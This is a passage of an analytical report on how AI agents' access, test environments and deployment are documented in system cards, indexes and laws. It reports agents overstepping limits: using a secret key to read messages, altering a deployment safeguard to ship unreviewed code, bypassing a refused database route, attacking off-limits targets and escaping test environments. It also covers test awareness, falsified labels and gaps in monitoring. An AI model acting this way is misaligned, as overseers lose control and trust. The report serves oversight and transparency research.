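Some of the Index's figures changed after its release in February 2026. The University of Cambridge's press release from that month, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 198 missing fields and five agents with known incidents. The version that Staufer and colleagues published at the FAccT conference in June gives 227 and eight. The press release also lists browser agents as the least transparent type, with 64% of their safety fields missing, compared with 63% for enterprise agents. These two percentages were probably swapped, because the five browser agents have 40 safety fields in total and no whole number of fields out of 40 rounds to 64%. The conference version ranks enterprise agents as the least transparent.

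The Index's home page has the newer total of missing fields but still presents the 2025 edition, which describes the agents as of 31 December 2025. The Index acknowledges that it is a snapshot, archives the web pages it cites, and accepts corrections through a form. It is therefore good evidence of what developers had published by the end of 2025, and could help someone investigating an accident from early 2026. It is much weaker evidence of what an agent can access now, as Claude Code's new default shows.

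The Index is also limited by language, since its annotators used documents in English and Mandarin. A product documented mainly in Japanese or Korean could look less transparent than it is, or be missing altogether. Two native Chinese speakers reviewed the coverage of safety frameworks. Only one of the five Chinese agents had a documented framework, though Staufer and colleagues caution that the others may comply with standards without saying so publicly.

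The Index also leaves out agents that companies use only internally and agents built for one specialised field. Staufer and colleagues argue that widely used, general-purpose products are likely to have the greatest effect, and that covering fewer agents allows more depth. This is a reasonable use of seven annotators' time, but an agent's popularity is a poor guide to what it can access. The bank's payments agent in *Policy Cards* can move customers' money, yet it would fail the practicality test both because it is in-house and because it is specialised. The Index would also exclude an AI company's internal agents, including any that can change the company's own code.

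## How system cards describe test and deployment environments

The most complete safety entries in the AI Agent Index often rely on a system card for the underlying model. These cards report tests, each run with a particular harness, set of tools and arrangement for network access. An environment description is an account of the tools, network access, credentials, data and supervision that an agent had in a test or has in deployment.

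A system card may describe both the environment in which evaluators tested the model and the one in which customers or the developer's staff use it. Test results apply to actual use only to the extent that the two environments match. Customers also change settings, so it helps to distinguish three set-ups: the tested configuration, which evaluators ran; the default configuration, which the developer ships; and the deployed configuration, which a given customer runs.

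Suppose the office assistant's developer tests it on an imitation mailbox, without the script tool, and it never sends an unauthorised message. The developer then ships it with the script tool and a rule that requires approval before it sends messages, and one customer turns the rule off. The test result is still correct, but this customer's assistant has a tool it wasn't tested with and no longer needs approval to send messages.

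Differences between the test and deployment environments can distort results in either direction. If evaluators turn off a safeguard, the agent will probably look less safe than it is in the product. If they leave out a tool, a credential or a network connection, it will probably look safer, because it had fewer ways to do damage. Readers cannot correct for a difference that a card mentions but does not describe.

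### From one product to many

OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent is an early example of a card about a product. OpenAI supplied all the main parts, including the hosted computer the agent worked on, so one description could cover most users.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a model that runs in ChatGPT, in the coding agent Codex and in software that other companies build, so there is no single deployment environment to describe. OpenAI instead gives each test its own set-up and describes safeguards that apply across products. On 29 September, almost four weeks after publication, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra. Most tests in the main text gave the model one bounded task, whereas dots run continuously.

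Anthropic sells one model in two configurations. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. A card that covers both must specify which configuration produced each result. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz refers to Mythos by default and distinguishes Fable where the difference matters. That is reasonable for questions about capability, since the underlying model is the same, but a Mythos result is a poor guide to what Fable's safeguards would block.

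The software around the model can also distort a test of its capability. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's card on a biology trial in which teams of experts using Mythos 5.2 ran into significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these to particular product interfaces and tool use, not necessarily to the model. Teams with better software might have achieved more with the same model.

### Eight items in the Astra card

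The table below shows which of eight items the Astra card describes for each of three environments. In one test, experts supervised the model while it looked for unknown security flaws in a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. In another, OpenAI simulated the work that its staff give to Codex. The last column covers actual use inside OpenAI. "Absent" means the card's account of that environment omits the item.

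| Item | Browser and kernel test | Simulated Codex work | Use inside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Partly stated: debuggers, disassemblers and similar | Partly stated: those of the usual Codex harness, with simulated replies | Absent |
| Network access | Partly stated: web access, with no limits given | Partly stated: a language model wrote the tools' replies | Partly stated: stronger isolation for higher-risk research |
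| Credentials | Absent | Partly stated: only through examples of misuse | Absent |
| Harness | Stated: standard Codex, with up to 64 helper agents | Stated: production Codex with its own system prompt | Partly stated: "coding agents" |
| Time and token budget | Partly stated: hours taken, but no limits | Partly stated: one new turn per task | Absent |
| Human approval | Partly stated: experts supervised but could not give ideas | Absent | Partly stated: staff can stop work, but no rules for approving actions |
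| Monitoring | Stated: experts watched for safety | Stated: an automated monitor graded every turn | Stated: covers all tool use and the model's reasoning |
| Differences from the product | Partly stated: web access and little human guidance, but no direct comparison | Stated: internal work differs from customers' work | Partly stated: external monitoring follows the internal design |

The card describes the harness and monitoring best, and credentials worst. It mentions "enhanced access controls" for internal use, but these restrict who can access Astra's checkpoints, the stored copies of the model. They do not show which systems the model can access.

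The browser test also shows how a tester can misjudge an environment. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the browser build lacked some of the production version's security protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. If OpenAI had published only the earlier result and described the target as "a widely deployed browser", readers would have overestimated what the model had done.

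A smaller example comes from a biology test that OpenAI is retiring. The model received five candidate proteins and had to find the ones that would bind to a target. OpenAI did not tell it that exactly one would bind, but some interim versions of the model worked this out from a setting in the test environment whose name contained "single_true". Even an accurate description of the instructions would have left out this information, which was available to the model.

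### How the set-up changes the result

The clearest comparison of a tested and a default configuration is in simulated workplace tasks involving email, messaging, sales and similar applications. OpenAI made the instructions deliberately ambiguous and counted unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or leaked data. It ran each model with and without the default confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user.

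| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Astra's overall rate is less than a fifth of Sol's without the policy and a little over a third of Sol's with it. Both comparisons are fair, but the second is closer to what customers would notice when they switched models. The policy is only an instruction, and while it made a large difference to the older model, it made a small one to Astra, which still made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases. A customer who needs to rule out such payments would need to restrict the model's permissions instead.

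OpenAI ran several other alignment tests without the safeguards that customers have. Its deception tests omitted an instruction, present in all of OpenAI's own products, that is meant to prevent deceptive behaviour. These choices make sense for studying the model by itself, but the results probably overstate how often the product would mislead a user. Customers who build on the API and write their own instructions may have a setup closer to the tested one than to the default.

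Monitoring in deployment depends on the interface. For Astra, OpenAI added a system that reads the agent's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation when it detects something serious. It works differently across products:

- In Codex and ChatGPT, the system can stop the agent, and in some products the user can review the explanation and resume.
- Some requests through the Responses API, a programming interface for agents, carry no lasting conversation identifier. The system can raise an alert but cannot link these requests together or pause the conversation automatically.
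- The older Chat Completions API has no such monitoring for Astra, because the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there.

A record with the entry "monitored: yes" would be wrong for some customers. Even where coverage is complete, the monitoring system runs alongside the agent and doesn't check each action beforehand, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the system intervenes.

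The simulation of Codex work is closer to real use than most tests are. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, removed the final turn of each conversation, and had the new model produce a replacement. A language model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed workspace. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's.

OpenAI also measured how realistic the simulation was by giving a judge model pairs of real and simulated runs and asking which was real. The judge picked the simulated Astra run 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. However, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Part of this gap may reflect differences between models, since the original runs came from several. An agent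 that suspects a test may behave better than it would in real use, but OpenAI found a similar reduction in serious flags when it excluded the runs that mentioned a possible test. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it, and this check would miss those runs.

### Audit Cards

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard way to report the circumstances of an evaluation. It argues that even a rigorous test can mislead if the report leaves out who ran it and under what conditions. An audit card would cover the auditor's identity, the scope of the evaluation, the methods, the resources and access available to the auditor, the integrity of the process, and the arrangements for review. The authors compared existing evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as conflicts of interest and how much access the evaluators had to the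 model.

The Astra card does well on some of these points. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of the model for deception and sabotage in six environments. It had three days for testing and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

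The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did not finish testing whether Astra can evade monitors while working as an agent, so it makes no claim about how well monitoring works overall. It also reported that the API sometimes failed to return summaries of the model's reasoning. In long simulated cyber tasks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing. If customers have the same problem, any monitoring that relies on the summaries will have large gaps.

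The account of Apollo's work has less detail on the other items in an audit card. It doesn't mention payment, who could edit the published findings, or whether anyone else reviewed the results. These omissions make it harder to judge how independent the test was, though they don't suggest that the findings are wrong. Readers may care more about independence when the results are favourable.

An audit card would improve the description of a test but would not supply the missing information about deployment. It documents the evaluator's access to the model, but a customer mainly needs to know what the model itself can access. Someone applying the test results to the office assistant would need both kinds of information.

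### Agents that work inside the developer

A developer's own staff often use a model before anyone else does, and may give it access that no customer's agent has. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers complete otherwise infeasible software migrations during prerelease testing. Internal use also matters more as models take on more AI research. Mowshowitz cites an estimate from the evaluation group METR that AI is making research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast.

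OpenAI describes the controls on internal use of Astra in some detail. The Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, required safeguards even before release because of the model's cyber skills and ability to act autonomously. The model had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and its use was then restricted for a period before it became widely available as a coding agent. Automated monitoring covers all of the model's tool use, including in training and evaluations, and alerts people who can stop the work. OpenAI paused any work that did not comply.

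All of this concerns supervision. The section on internal deployment does not list the systems Astra can read or change, or the credentials it holds. Some clues appear elsewhere in the card, in four examples of serious misbehaviour from the Codex simulation:

- Astra used a service's secret key to read workplace messages when the user had asked only for help with duplicate notifications.
- It changed a safeguard on a deployment script in order to release code that nobody had reviewed.
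- It added test users directly to a database after the normal route had refused access.
- It set up an hourly helper agent with every available action enabled and approval turned off, although the task needed much less.

These tasks came from real internal work, so they suggest coding agents at OpenAI may operate near live credentials, deployment scripts, databases and the company's chat system. The evidence is indirect, because a language model wrote the tools' replies and could have invented a key that no real workspace contained. Oddly, a reader learns more about internal access from the examples of misuse than from the section on internal use. OpenAI also reports that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though its total number of flags fell, which makes the missing entry on credentials more important.

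The newer cards do not seem to have changed much in this respect. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section on internal deployment, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarizes in one remark that the controls resemble those on external use. The card also classifies GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model OpenAI has released at its "High" level for AI self-improvement. At that level, whether the model can edit training code or start experiments by itself matters for safety as well as productivity.

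Anthropic's cards include an overall judgement of the risk that its models act against the intentions of their developer or users. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 records that the company had assessed Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk". A rating like this combines the model's behavioural tendencies, capabilities and access. If the rating stays the same while the company gives its agents more access, an outsider cannot tell whether better behaviour offset the change or nobody reassessed the risk.

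### Accounts before and after the 2026 incidents

During 2026, several developers' models acted outside the environments their testers intended. OpenAI's best-known case is the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It involved earlier OpenAI models and, according to OpenAI, centered on hard problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a restricted target. OpenAI has published a separate technical report on the incident.

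AISI refers to recent cases in which models attacked real open-source projects that other software depends on. It also notes earlier incidents in which models from companies other than OpenAI wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated, then went beyond their assigned task. An evaluator's description of an environment as a closed test is therefore not enough to show that the agent could affect only test systems, or that it would know when it was affecting real ones.

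The public description of ExploitGym's environment has since become more specific. For Astra, OpenAI used an updated version that blocks software package installation and stays offline throughout each run. OpenAI says these restrictions discourage cheating and make it harder for a model to get out of the environment. The wording implies that the earlier version did not guarantee both conditions. Readers of older results would want to know which version was used, because the name "ExploitGym" alone does not indicate whether the agent was offline.

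OpenAI also strengthened the isolation of higher-risk research within its own infrastructure, so that a breach in one place should not give access to the internet or other internal networks. It now tests those boundaries automatically and continuously. These details are more useful for an access record than a general assurance that tests are "sandboxed", though outsiders cannot see which research counts as higher-risk.

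The incident also led to new tests. For the test in which Astra never went beyond its authorised target, OpenAI planted off-limits targets in some of the hardest ExploitGym problems. OpenAI's launch announcement gave Sol's rate as 48%, while the system card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort. The figures probably reflect different settings, but a reader who saw only one would not know that the setting mattered.

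Further tests cover contact between agents, which OpenAI had observed in connection with the incident. On the ExploitGym problems, Sol speculated about finding other agents in 43% of a sample of runs, and Astra in under 4%. In another test, the agent had no internet connection but could reach an imitation message board containing improper instructions. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. None of these tests covers agents working for the same user in the same harness, although OpenAI had noticed such agents communicating in internal testing. An inventory of each agent's tools could miss this kind of contact if it treated every agent as working alone.

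Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the card's alignment section. It said it had not built training environments to prepare the model for the test with planted targets or to reproduce the incident, though training did penalise cheating in other tasks. It added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The announcement had cited the 0% figure to support calling Astra the company's most aligned model. The revised card describes the result more cautiously and explains that the test covers two planted services in unusually difficult challenges.

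AISI's results justified that caution. AISI gave Astra simulated security challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in bounds, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra had scored 0% in OpenAI's test, so its behaviour depended heavily on the environment and on how clearly the instructions described the limits.

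The 12% would be much weaker evidence about real situations if Astra attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation. Every tool call in AISI's test was simulated, and Astra often considered that possibility, sometimes correctly pointing out flaws in the simulation. AISI accepts this objection and is running follow-up experiments. But models in earlier incidents wrongly judged real systems to be simulations, so a model's belief that it is in a simulation is little reassurance.

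Anthropic's rating also changed between models released that year, from very low for Fable 5 to low for the 5.2 models in November. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with the November rating. His outline of the November card lists sections on sandbox escapes and on whether the model would publish harmful content to public package registries. Developers are now testing for specific kinds of behaviour outside the intended environment, which is more informative than the one-word change in the rating.

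### Reasons for keeping descriptions short

System cards are long, but they often describe any one environment in only a few sentences. OpenAI says it leaves out some details for security reasons. The card's chapter on safeguards publicly summarizes an internal report, which contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI also withholds the names and exact configurations of the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, because some copies may still be vulnerable. That is a strong reason, but it should weaken as the software's makers fix the flaws.

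Developers also have a reason not to publish test environments in full, because later models may encounter them in their training data and recognise them. OpenAI suspects that this inflated Astra's perfect score on one public security benchmark. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that. In response, OpenAI built a version of the benchmark with flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended.

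Neither reason justifies leaving out the basic facts. In the same card, OpenAI describes PostTrainBench Lite, a test in which the model has to improve a small language model. OpenAI lists the hardware (one graphics processor), the internet access, the stored datasets, the five-hour limit, the exact combinations of models and tasks, and the scoring formula. For the browser test, it could similarly have listed the time allowed, the credentials and the limits on network access without naming the browser.

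In his commentary on the Fable 5.2 card, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers data and then decides by feel whether the model has crossed a threshold. He asks what higher number would have triggered the next threshold. A developer that concludes its internal agents pose a low risk could similarly state which new credential or network connection would make it reconsider.

More detail makes a system card longer and harder to use. Mowshowitz skips the parts of OpenAI's card that look as expected, but accepts that they need to be there in case something goes wrong. Environment descriptions are a good example. Few people would read a table of network settings and credentials on launch day, but an investigator would need it after an accident, and it would be much more credible if the developer had published it before the accident.

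## What laws and reporting frameworks ask about agents

A developer largely decides how much of an agent's environment to describe in a system card. Laws and reporting frameworks set the same questions for many companies, and some make answering compulsory. Who receives the answers also varies. The maker of the office assistant might tell the public that the assistant reads mail and sends it only with approval. It might give a customer's security team the full list of tools and credentials, and tell a regulator in confidence that the assistant once leaked a salary file. Most outsiders would see only the first of these disclosures.

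A legal duty to document an agent doesn't guarantee that the public can read the documents. Much of the information EU law requires goes to officials or business customers, while reports under the main international framework are voluntary but all published in full.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The Hiroshima AI Process began at the G7 summit in May 2023 and led to a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The OECD runs a reporting framework in which organisations explain how they apply the code. It launched in February 2025, and version 2.0 followed in May 2026. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, organisations submitted 31 reports under the new version between June and September.

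Reports can come from model developers, from companies that build applications on other companies' models, and from organisations that only use AI. At the launch, the OECD (2026) listed more than 50 organisations that had pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google were not on the list, though an organisation can report without having pledged. Counting reports gives a company with millions of users the same weight as one with five employees.

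The form, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, has one question on whether the organisation develops or deploys agentic AI. Organisations that answer yes then tick the categories of control they apply. The maker of the office assistant could truthfully tick all four main categories:

| Category on the form | What would justify the tick | What a reader still wouldn't know |
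|---|---|---|
| Constraints on the action space | Deletion is off | Which tools are on, and which accounts they use |
| Human oversight or ways to interrupt | Sending waits for the user | That edits to shared documents don't |
| Monitoring | An alert after an unusual number of tool calls | Whether anyone responds to the alert |
| Logging of actions | The harness logs each tool call for 90 days | Who can read the logs |

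A competitor whose agent could delete documents and send mail freely could also tick all four, as long as the agent had some kind of limit, stop button, alert and log. The form has no question about an agent's autonomy level and no list of its tools. The "Tools used" field, which appears after most questions, refers to AI risk management products listed in an OECD catalogue, not to the tools an agent can call.

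Other questions about agents cover practices for identifying risks from tool use and autonomous action, with space to specify them, and risks from agents interacting with each other. A question on emergency controls includes interrupting a sequence of actions, overriding tool permissions and revoking an agent's authority. Organisations can report whether they restrict outbound internet access and disable or simulate high-impact capabilities during tests. They can also report whether they tell end users when a system is buying things, sending messages or changing files on their behalf. This would not help website owners who cannot tell which agent is visiting, because they are not the agent's end users.

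### What 31 organisations reported

The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, analyses these answers. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. They range from an organisation that runs only a few agents for its own research to one with thousands of product releases that include agentic features. Twenty of the 26 (77%) report specific practices for identifying risks from agents, and 16 describe how they handle agents when managing risk over a system's lifecycle.

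Only 8 of the 26 organisations (31%) describe assessing the whole system, which includes the model, its tools, data, memory and connected systems, and the workflows and surroundings in which people use it. This assessment matters most for an access record because an agent's reach depends on how those parts combine. Such an assessment doesn't seem to require a large staff, since one organisation with fewer than ten employees checks which connectors and tools each AI product can reach and "what it could do without human action".

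The figure of 8 could understate how many of the reporting organisations assess their agents this way, because some might do so without describing it on the form. It could also overstate how common the practice is among companies in general, since organisations that volunteer a report probably take more interest in governance than those that don't. The 8 organisations have described a method, but someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a mailbox would need the results for that agent, which a report about a whole organisation is unlikely to include.

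The OECD also does not check whether the answers are true. Its secretariat confirms that the organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has provided working links. The FAQ in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* repeats word for word the earlier version's rule that the OECD "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". Organisations attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD can ask for non-public supporting information, and may delist an organisation if the information turns out to be inaccurate or the organisation acts against its own submission. But somebody would first have to discover the error, and answers as general as the four ticks above are hard to prove wrong.

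### The EU's rules

Under the AI Act's definition, an AI system functions "with varying levels of autonomy", as summarised in *Agentic AI* by CEDPO, a confederation of European data protection organisations. The Act doesn't define those levels. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the ability to call outside tools as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own, but the Act's most general documentation duties apply to the model.

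Under those duties, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model a shorter set of information, including how the model can interact with outside software. It must also publish a summary of the training data, so the public can learn roughly where the data came from, but not what an agent built on the model can access.

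An annex lets the European Commission consider a model's level of autonomy and the tools it has access to when deciding whether the model poses "systemic risk", meaning risk on a scale that could affect the whole EU market. Officials may therefore look at some of the facts an access record would contain, but the annex doesn't require anyone to publish them.

The code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. For each model with systemic risk, signatories send the AI Office a report on the model's capabilities, affordances and expected use, including its use in developing or overseeing other models. The code also lists access to tools and the level of human oversight among the sources of risk to consider. An honest report could come close to an environment description, and it would cover some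 internal use. The public receives at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

A separate set of rules covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider must document the product as well as the model, including how the system interacts with other software. It must also design the system so that people can oversee it to a degree that suits its autonomy and context of use. The office assistant would probably not be high-risk while it counted replies to invitations, but it could become high-risk if a customer used it to rank applicants. Many high-risk systems also need an entry in a public database, which describes the system's purpose and basic operation but not its credentials or approval rules.

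These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The EU Council gave final approval on 29 June to amendments that move key high-risk deadlines, according to AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026), a trade newsletter. Buyers may therefore find that a supplier does not yet have such documentation.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, covers developers of the largest AI models, with extra duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. It doesn't cover a company that only builds an office assistant on someone else's model. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before releasing a new model to third parties, sending catastrophic risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and reporting critical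 safety incidents to that office.

The public report has seven basic items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of them concerns tools, permissions or autonomy. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state whether outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can satisfy these requirements. The law therefore requires developers to publish some information, but not the details about credentials and network access that system cards often omit.

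The safety framework is more relevant to agents. It must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms (DLA Piper, 2025). The developer must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification. If a framework barred internal agents from releasing code without a person's review, and the developer let them release it unreviewed, the developer would have broken the law as well as its own policy. A specific commitment therefore has more force than anything in a voluntary report, but developers also have a reason to avoid making one.

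Amendments to *SB 53* removed risk assessments for internally used models from its public disclosure requirements, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Large developers instead send summaries of these assessments to the Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but it will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn how many incidents there were without learning which agent was involved or what it could access.

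There is a reasonable case for this confidentiality. A list of the internal systems that a developer's agents can change would help an attacker, and the developer may be more candid with an office that won't publish it. But a summary of risk doesn't have to include such a list, so an official who reads that internal agents pose a low risk would still have to ask what access that conclusion assumed.

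Developers can also redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit, and to keep the full text for five years. This is better for outsiders than silent omission because they can see what to ask about. But the rule applies only to material the developer wrote down, so a document that never mentioned credentials would need no redaction.

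The Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, a maximum that legislators reduced from $10 million. The fine alone is probably a weak deterrent for a developer large enough to have the extra duties, but a public finding that it had broken its own safety framework could harm it more.

### Disclosure to investors

Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft that the non-profit coalition released for testing in July, helps companies apply existing financial and sustainability reporting standards to AI. The recommendations are voluntary and cover governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets for the company as a whole.

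Under the guiding principle of materiality, a company should disclose information if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's main readers. It should leave out the rest, because unnecessary detail can hide what matters. None of the ten recommended disclosures is specifically about an agent's tools or autonomy, but some facts about access could still be material. For example, an investor in the bank from *Policy Cards* would probably want to know that software could move customers' money without an employee's approval, but wouldn't need to know the exact limit on payments to existing payees.

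The draft suggests asking where risk is concentrated among suppliers and customers, which thresholds trigger a report to the board or the public, and who carries out audits. Good answers would help show who is accountable for an agent, but they would do little to help a user decide whether to connect a mailbox to it. The Partnership on AI's *Investors need better information about how companies are using AI* acknowledges that system cards, regulatory reports and incident reports serve different audiences.

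### How the requirements compare

No scheme in the table below requires a public list of what a particular agent can access. The rules that come closest produce documents for officials or business customers.

| Scheme | Binding? | Unit reported | Access recorded | Autonomy recorded | Public? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima framework 2.0 | No | Organisation | Categories of control | No level; types of oversight | Yes, in full | OECD secretariat, for completeness only |
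| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Model | How the model can interact with outside software | No level | Only a summary of training data | AI Office, which can request the documents |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, with key deadlines postponed | System | Interactions with other software | Oversight must suit the system's autonomy | Partly, through a database | Mostly the provider, with national authorities able to investigate |
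| EU code of practice, systemic-risk models | Only for developers that sign | Model | Affordances, including tools | Level of human oversight, as a source of risk | At most a summary | AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Model and developer | No dedicated item | No dedicated item | Framework and model report; internal-use summaries are confidential | Attorney General can enforce; no routine check of each report |
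| Partnership on AI recommendations | No | Company | Only if material | Only if material | Yes | No dedicated checker |

Several cells depend on what a developer chooses to write. A signatory to the code could give the AI Office a tool-by-tool account or two sentences on "agentic use". Both would mention affordances, but only someone who read the report could tell how useful it was.

### Whether a common form would help

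The first version of the Hiroshima framework had little standardisation, and the submissions to it differed in length and scope. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, reviewed the 24 submissions, surveyed 110 people in the AI community and interviewed some of those involved. The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on models. A buyer comparing two suppliers could easily have found company policy described in one submission and a single product in the other.

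A common form could solve that problem and save work. Partnership on AI's *Shaping AI transparency processes with NIST* describes how documentation requirements differ between Colorado, California and Texas. The French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima form with the EU's rules. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the form's questions relate to EU requirements, and 58% of those align strongly or partly. That overlap is promising for a company that wants to reuse its paperwork, although it covers slightly under half of all the questions.

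Small companies might gain the most from a fixed set of questions. The OECD estimated that the pilot form would take three to four hours to complete, which is manageable for a firm without a policy department. Some stakeholders told Bogen and colleagues that just deciding what to include in the open-ended first version took enough time to put companies off.

The objection is that companies can do well on a form by having an answer instead of a good practice. Many questions in the first version were, in effect, "Does your organisation do X?", and Bogen and colleagues found that the answers gave little detail about how. Most answers were hard to verify, and most organisations did not clearly distinguish what they already did from what they planned. Some of the developers best able to give details referred readers to their published policies instead. Observers and participants might come to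 see the reports as a compliance or public relations exercise.

Version 2.0 addresses some of this by using tick-boxes alongside free text. The ticks let readers count practices across organisations, as the OECD did in December, but they also make it easier to give a minimal answer. Companies may not want their reports to be much more comparable than that, because comparison could show where their practices fall short of competitors'. Participants interviewed by University of Tokyo researchers objected to a proposed system for ranking or scoring reports. Their objection may be self-interested, but the first AI Agent Index also decided against scores.

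Both sides have a point, and which is right depends mostly on how specific the questions are. Almost any answer to "Do you constrain your agents' action space?" would be true, but a customer could disprove a false answer to "Which outside services can this agent change without a person's approval?" in an afternoon. If a form asked only specific questions like that one, readers could compare products and would notice blank answers. But the form would have to cover individual agents, and a company with agentic features in thousands of product releases can't reasonably fill in one for each.

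A workable compromise would be to require such answers only for agents that can change something outside the company or handle other people's private data without approval. The office assistant would qualify because it edits colleagues' shared documents without asking anyone, but an internal agent that only searches published manuals would not. Bogen and colleagues recommend a mix of structured and open questions, so companies could still use free text to describe practices that don't fit the form. They also recommend that organisations identify which parts of a submission an independent auditor has reviewed, who the auditor was and what the review found. A reader could then give an audited answer about credentials more weight than an unaudited one.

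## When a record supports the claim that an agent cannot do something

After an accident, a full record of an agent's tools and credentials could help rule the agent out as the cause. Saying that the agent could not have done it can mean that the model lacked the ability, whatever its access, or that the deployment gave it no opportunity, however capable it was. A record of tools and permissions is evidence that the agent had no opportunity, but it is almost no evidence that the model lacked the ability.

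### Ability and opportunity

Philosophers draw the same distinction about people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player at the service line with a racquet and ball has the general ability to serve and the specific ability to do it now. She keeps the general ability but lacks the specific one when she is miles from a court and has no racquet. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* makes a similar point about a vase, which remains fragile even in bubble wrap. An agent without a mail tool is like the player without a racquet, because it can send a message as soon as an administrator connects the tool.

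Kittle, in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, says an ability can be general because an agent can have it without an opportunity to use it, or because it covers a wide range of circumstances. Since a test in one harness covers only some of those circumstances, failing it is weak evidence of a wider inability.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out what it would take to show a real lack of ability. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. Their "inability argument" has to hold in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. It has six steps:

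1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the ways in which the system or its users could cause the harm if nothing restricted them.
2. The team designs safer "proxy tasks", chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies either.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks, even after extra training on human demonstrations of them.
4. That training would have brought out the ability if the system had it.
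5. The system will stay incapable throughout the deployment, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the system are.

For example, a system might gain power by earning money and copying itself across the internet. A proxy task might be to set up an account on a site for paid online work. Clymer and colleagues expect inability arguments to stop working as models improve, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some dangerous abilities. The argument already fails at the third step for acts that worry an office assistant's customers, such as deleting a file or forwarding a message.

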